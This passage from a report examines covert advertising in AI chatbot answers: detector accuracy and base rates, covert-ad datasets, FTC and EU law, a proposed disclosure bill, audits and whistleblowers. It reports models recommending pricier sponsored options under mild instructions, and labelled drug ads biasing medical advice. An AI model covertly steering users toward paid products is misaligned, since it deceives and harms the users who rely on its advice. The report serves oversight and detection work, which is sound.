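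User complaints are not reliable evidence of hidden ads. In December 2025, before ChatGPT had any ads, a paying user asked it about Windows encryption, got a link to shop at Target, and posted an angry complaint. Gizmodo's *Disgruntled ChatGPT users think ads have rolled out* explains that the link wasn't an ad, although Target had recently announced a feature connecting ChatGPT to its store. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) mentions widespread speculation among users who thought they saw paid placements in answers. People evidently mistake other content for ads as well as missing real ones, and a real hidden ad might attract much the same complaints.

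The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence against the crudest kind of hidden advertising. If a major assistant regularly added sales pitches like the one for the Bird & Blend bottle, some of its users would collect examples, and the provider would have broken an explicit promise. A small increase in how often the assistant names a brand could go unnoticed for much longer.

Companies that run their own chatbots on someone else's model have attracted less attention. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions mildly encouraged it. The experiment doesn't measure how many businesses give such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* also found that, among twelve models, users could defeat the sponsored recommendation without a detector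 by making a short request for a comparison table.

### Covert ads by people

Nobody has a collection of confirmed covert ads from live chatbots, so the closest real examples are ads that people post on social media. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, lists 543 formal ads, 52 other ads with a disclosure and 751 without one, which means about 94% of the ads that weren't formal were undisclosed. The researchers found ads through automatic analysis and manually checked its accuracy, so the exact share depends on how well the analysis recognized them.

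Zheng and colleagues built CHASM, a collection of RedNote posts, to test whether models can recognize covert ads. Their annotators browsed the platform from three new accounts in September and October 2024 and left out posts labeled as ads. Of the 4,992 posts they kept, 612 are covert ads and 1,127 are honest posts that mention a product.

Five students labelled the posts. One annotator first decided whether a post was about a product or service, and if it was, three annotators voted on whether it was an ad. Their initial agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers also mixed in 50 test posts, which they had labelled by agreeing among themselves rather than by checking payment records. Single annotators matched the researchers' labels 78% of the time, and the voting procedure matched them 94% of the time.

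Zheng and colleagues then tested 15 models without training them on the posts. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.60. It found 84% of the covert ads, but more than half of its warnings were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 92%, but only 27% of its warnings were correct. Fine-tuning on CHASM raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, from 0.42 to 0.76. All of these models are now old, and a current one might do considerably better.

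Even the fine-tuned model scores far below the F1 of over 0.99 that Heineking and colleagues' best detector reached on familiar simulated ads. Part of the gap comes from the labels, because no detector can perfectly match annotators who disagree this often. The fine-tuned model also had only about 490 covert ads to learn from, and some of the clues were in images or comments. Simulated ads may be easy to find partly because the author changes where the ad begins, whereas one person writes the whole of a RedNote post. Honest product posts are also hard to tell from the ads because they share the same subject and often the same enthusiasm. A detector for chatbot answers would face both problems if the model wrote the ad and the advice together.

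For *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2026) collected 3,360 YouTube videos from 939 channels likely to reach children and teenagers. In 45.5% of them, the creator hadn't used YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" label properly. Every video contained a segment that viewers had marked as sponsored, so this isn't the rate for all children's videos. Some creators may have announced the sponsor aloud, so a missing label doesn't always mean a hidden ad. GPT-5.4 assigned the other labels in the data, such as the type of product and possible legal problems, after the researchers had reviewed samples and revised its instructions.

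The viewers had marked those segments with SponsorBlock, a browser extension that lets its other users skip them. People can detect ads quite well on YouTube because one attentive viewer can warn others about the same video. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so someone who spots an ad in one answer can't mark it for anyone else.

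## Whether detection can support oversight of commercial content

The best current detector is accurate enough for an ad blocker, at least for ads that a model inserts into a finished answer. It could also give a regulator a list of answers worth investigating. It can't prove that a company broke the law, because that depends on whether someone paid, which the text doesn't show. Regulators need other evidence to prove that, such as contracts or controlled tests.

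### What each use demands

Users can tolerate errors in an ad blocker because each one usually does them little harm. A user might read 20 answers a day, 1 in 100 of which contains a covert-rational ad by a newer model. On such ads, the figures from Heineking and colleagues give the ModernBERT token classifier a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of about 0.22%, so it would wrongly flag an answer about every three weeks and miss an ad about once every 15 months. The MiniLM sentence classifier, with a recall of 62.7% and about 1% false positives, would wrongly flag an answer about every five days and miss an ad about every two weeks. Some users might accept even these error rates, especially if the blocker highlights ads instead of removing them.

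An investigator can tolerate many missed ads, because a campaign leaves more than one to find. If an auditor collects 100 answers with ads, and a detector catches each one independently with a probability of only 5%, the chance that it misses them all is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

False alarms are a bigger burden for the investigator, since someone has to check them. If those 100 answers were part of a sample of 10,000, a detector with ModernBERT's false-positive rate would produce about 22 false flags along with the 5 real ones. One person could read all 27 in an afternoon. That would give the investigator a short list of brands to ask about, though it wouldn't settle who had paid.

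A detector used to prove a breach must raise almost no false alarms. If 1 answer in 1,000 contains an ad, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 99% of its flags to be right. That is roughly 200 times lower than ModernBERT's rate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector had reached it, researchers would have to run the detector on about 300,000 organic answers without a single false alarm, and they would have to know that nobody had paid to influence any of those answers. Heineking and colleagues had 4,316 organic answers.

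### When ads are rare

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on the base rate b:

precision = b × recall / [b × recall + (1 − b) × false-positive rate]

For ModernBERT and a base rate of 1 in 100, this gives

0.01 × 0.989 / (0.01 × 0.989 + 0.99 × 0.0022) ≈ 0.82

The table shows how quickly precision falls as covert-rational ads become rarer:

| Share of answers with an ad | ModernBERT flags that are right | MiniLM flags that are right |
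|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 0.6% |

Nobody knows which row applies to hidden ads in a live assistant. The first row matches the rate of displayed ads that Search Engine Land found on ChatGPT's free plan, but hidden ads are probably much rarer. If an assistant had no hidden ads, ModernBERT would still flag about 220 of every 100,000 answers, so even many flags don't show that an assistant carries hidden ads.

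An auditor could allow for the expected false alarms:

estimated share with ads = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If ModernBERT flagged 0.5% of answers, the estimated share of answers with ads would be about 0.28%. But this estimate depends on a false-positive rate based on only nine or ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%. Across that range, the estimated share falls from 0.4% to 0.1%, and ModernBERT's precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 falls from 50% to 20%. The uncertainty is even greater for an assistant whose organic answers differ in style from those in the test.

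Several flags for the same brand are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a detector mistakes a phrase from a company's website for advertising, it will probably make the same mistake whenever the assistant repeats the phrase.

### Harm to honest recommendations

False positives would therefore hurt companies with promotional websites more than rivals with plainer ones. An honest mention of a company could be removed because the assistant borrowed promotional wording from its website.

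A warning label does less damage than deletion, but it can still do harm. Wen and colleagues discuss the objection that disclosure reduces trust in a message in a way only weakly related to whether the message is true. A false label would therefore reduce trust in an honest recommendation. They suggest testing labels in experiments before using them widely, and adding a short note that a commercial connection doesn't make the information wrong. They would also set a high threshold for labeling, accepting more missed ads in return for fewer false labels.

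### What US law requires

The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* explains how the agency applies the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act to disguised ads. An ad whose disguise affects people's choices can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC considers how reasonable members of that group would understand the ad.

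Search engines are probably the closest precedent for chatbots. People expect a search engine to rank results impartially by relevance, so the FTC considers it deceptive to include or promote a result for payment without clearly saying so. FTC staff repeated this advice to search companies in 2013 because paid results had become harder to tell from ordinary ones. The same reasoning would seem to cover a chatbot provider that takes payment to rank a document higher before the model reads it. *FTC Outlines Five Don’ts for AI Chatbots*, a summary of the agency's advice by the law firm Fenwick, includes a warning against putting ads in a chat without making clear that they are paid.

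A label has to be prominent and simple, and people have to see it with the ad, not after they click. Even a prominent label can fail. In 1967 the FTC warned that an ad might copy a news article so exactly that the caption "ADVERTISEMENT" would be meaningless. Chatbots may have a similar problem, since many of Tang and colleagues' participants overlooked the label.

In a past FTC case, employees of a public relations firm posed as ordinary customers to review a client's games in Apple's app store. The reviews were deceptive because the employees hid their connection to the developer, not because of how the reviews were worded.

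A provider's own promises can make a case against it easier to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, so if OpenAI broke its promise to keep ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers, the agency wouldn't have to rely only on what people assume about chatbots.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the FTC went further with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's output against their reasonable expectations. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC is concerned with deliberate, undisclosed choices to put another goal ahead of accuracy, not with ordinary mistakes. A disclaimer buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and the further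 an answer departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure would have to be.

The proposal's example is a model that a company trains to correct "historical injustices" rather than to promote products. But a company that takes an undisclosed payment to recommend a particular coffee maker also puts another goal ahead of giving the best answer. The proposal would explain how the FTC interprets existing law without creating new legal duties.

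Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. They point out that developers make choices at every stage of training, so there is no unaltered model to use as a standard of accuracy. This objection is weaker for rules on hidden ads, because the FTC could ask whether a payment influenced the answer without deciding which coffee maker is best. The groups themselves support action against genuine deception.

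### What EU law requires

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to any business that deals with consumers. It bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the content makes the payment clear, and search results that don't clearly disclose ads or payments for a higher ranking. More generally, a business may not hide the commercial purpose of what it does if hiding it would probably affect a consumer's decision.

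A chatbot's answer may not count as editorial content, but the ban on undisclosed payments in search results could apply when an assistant searches for products. The general rule on commercial purpose probably fits hidden ads in chatbots best because it doesn't depend on format.

The Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on labelling ads, but they cover online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and show it to the public. An assistant that writes its own answers might not count as one. The largest platforms and search engines must also keep a public archive of their ads, including who paid for them. Hidden ads presumably wouldn't be in the archive, but an auditor could use it to learn which brands advertise with a provider and check whether its assistant's answers favour them.

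Regulators' approach to ads in chatbots was still unclear shortly before ChatGPT's ads were due to reach users across Europe on 24 August 2026, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). Neither the FTC nor any EU authority appears to have brought a public case over a hidden ad in a chatbot's answer.

### Mandatory labels

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require labels for much more than inserted ads. A company whose chatbot has over 50,000 monthly users would have to disclose any commercial arrangement that influenced an answer, including paid rankings, paid omissions, and instructions or training data that a third party provided or funded. If a coffee-maker company paid the chatbot's operator to leave out a rival, the answer would contain no ad for a detector to find.

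The bill also forbids companies from telling a chatbot to deny a commercial relationship when a user asks about one. A participant in Tang and colleagues' experiment asked such a question.

Labels depend on the provider's honesty, because a company that wants to hide an ad can leave off the label. The bill would also not cover smaller chatbots. Its disclosure rules concern deals with third parties, so they might not apply to an assistant that favours its own company's products.

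Promotion planted by outsiders is harder to classify. The bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money or other benefits that influences an AI's answer. Read literally, that definition could include a retailer's payment to a firm that posts promotional material for chatbots to find. But the chatbot's operator would have no record of that payment and might not know about it. The bill defines sponsored content more narrowly, covering only deals between the operator and someone else.

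Wen and colleagues propose labelling some of this material automatically, based on clear signals in the sources, such as affiliate links or the code websites use to mark sponsored links. A label would appear only when a source with such a signal had reached the model or supported a key claim. This should cause fewer false alarms than judging the tone of an answer, but a company can evade it by leaving out the signals. Wen and colleagues warn that companies that hide their commercial motives may do better than those that disclose them.

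Labelling an ad doesn't necessarily keep it from influencing the rest of the answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. A provider could therefore label every ad and still give biased advice if the model can read the ads.

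### Contracts and logs

The strongest evidence would come from the provider's records. A contract can show who paid and for what, and logs can show which instructions and documents reached the model. A regulator with access to the system could also ask the model the same question with and without the paid instruction and compare the answers, which would measure commercial influence much as Qiu and Mei define it.

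The House bill would require companies to keep an internal, real-time register of commercial arrangements that influence answers. Users could ask whether an arrangement had affected any answer in their conversation. But the bill doesn't require companies to publish the register, and a company that planned to deceive its users could leave a deal out. The company could also describe payment for promotion as something else, such as a data partnership, although the bill also counts exchanges of data and preferential access as commercial arrangements.

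The provider's records contain little about outsiders. If a retailer pays for posts that a chatbot later retrieves, its contract is with the firm that wrote them. A regulator could learn from the provider's logs that the posts affected an answer, but would have to get the payment records from the retailer or the firm.

### Repeated test queries

Auditors can find some paid influence without the provider's cooperation by asking many questions and comparing the answers. They might notice that a brand has risen in the rankings or a rival has disappeared, even if the wording isn't suspicious. Detecting a shift as large as the one in the drug test would take about 240 independent answers with the ad and 240 without.

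Wen and colleagues suggest asking a fixed set of questions daily for two weeks, then checking weekly. They estimate this would cost $50 to $300 using companies' developer interfaces. That is cheap, but an audit through those interfaces would miss ads that a provider adds only in its consumer app.

Auditors also need to vary their wording. In a small test with 30 pairs of questions, Wen and colleagues found that rephrasing a question always changed which websites the Gemini models cited. An auditor who used one wording before a suspected deal and another afterwards could mistake a change caused by the wording for paid influence.

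*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes other common problems for outside auditors, who see little of how a system works and have trouble building representative samples, which can bias their conclusions. Studies that recruit real people are hard to scale up and can't show what the same person would have seen with a different profile.

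Simulated users help with that last problem. *The DSA's Blind Spot* used pairs of TikTok accounts in December 2025, one simulating a user aged 16 or 17 and the other a user aged 20 or 21, and controlled for factors such as location and time of activity. An auditor of chatbots could do the same with accounts that differ only in a trait that advertisers might target. A provider could still evade the audit by recognizing the test accounts and giving them ad-free answers, or by targeting users whom the auditor hadn't thought to imitate.

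### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what an audit can't, such as an unwritten agreement or the reason for an unusual change in training. An employee's report could be the only practical way to find an ad campaign aimed at very few users. EU law bars employers from retaliating against people who report breaches of consumer-protection rules.

A company can reduce the risk of exposure by telling few people about a deal. Automation could have the same effect, since few employees may know how a particular answer came about if a system selects the ads and sets the prices. The provider's staff also know little about promotion that outsiders plant, though someone at the firm that wrote the posts would know about it. In any of these cases, a regulator would want documents to support one person's account.

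### Deterrence and false assurance

The case for detectors as a deterrent is that they can make hidden ads unprofitable without catching most of them. A company has a financial reason to avoid a hidden ad when

chance of a penalty × penalty > profit from the ad

The House bill would let users sue for up to $1,000 per violation, or for their actual losses if higher, and a court could triple the amount if the company acted knowingly. If a hidden mention earned a provider 5 cents, a 1 in 20,000 chance of paying $1,000 would cancel the profit.

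Evading detectors also has drawbacks for the provider, which may have to generate several drafts of each answer or accept ads that persuade fewer people, as in the experiment with books. Detectors could therefore protect users somewhat even when they miss the ads.

But the chance in the formula is the chance of a penalty, which is lower than the chance of a flag. If a regulator can't obtain contracts or logs, a company can dismiss each flag as a false alarm, and when covert ads are rare, most flags would be false alarms.

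One argument against relying on detectors is that they give false assurance. If 1% of answers contain a covert-rational ad, an answer that MiniLM doesn't flag still has about a 0.4% chance of containing one. Nobody has measured recall for ads mixed into the model's choice of words, so a clean result might be almost no evidence that an answer is free of them. A user who sees "no ads found" could easily take the answer for independent advice and trust it more.

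Regulators could make the same mistake by accepting a detector's clean result as evidence of compliance. Providers would then have a reason to tune their ads to evade the detector, or to sell influence over retrieval, where there may be no ad text to find. Companies that labelled their ads would be at a disadvantage to those that hid them well.

Where a detector is the only check, the greater danger is probably that readers will trust text containing ads it missed. Detectors are more likely to deter covert advertising where regulators can demand records, because even a weak flag can lead regulators to an advertising contract. An ad blocker's developer could also reduce misplaced trust by replacing "no ads found" with a narrower message, such as "no inserted product ad found".
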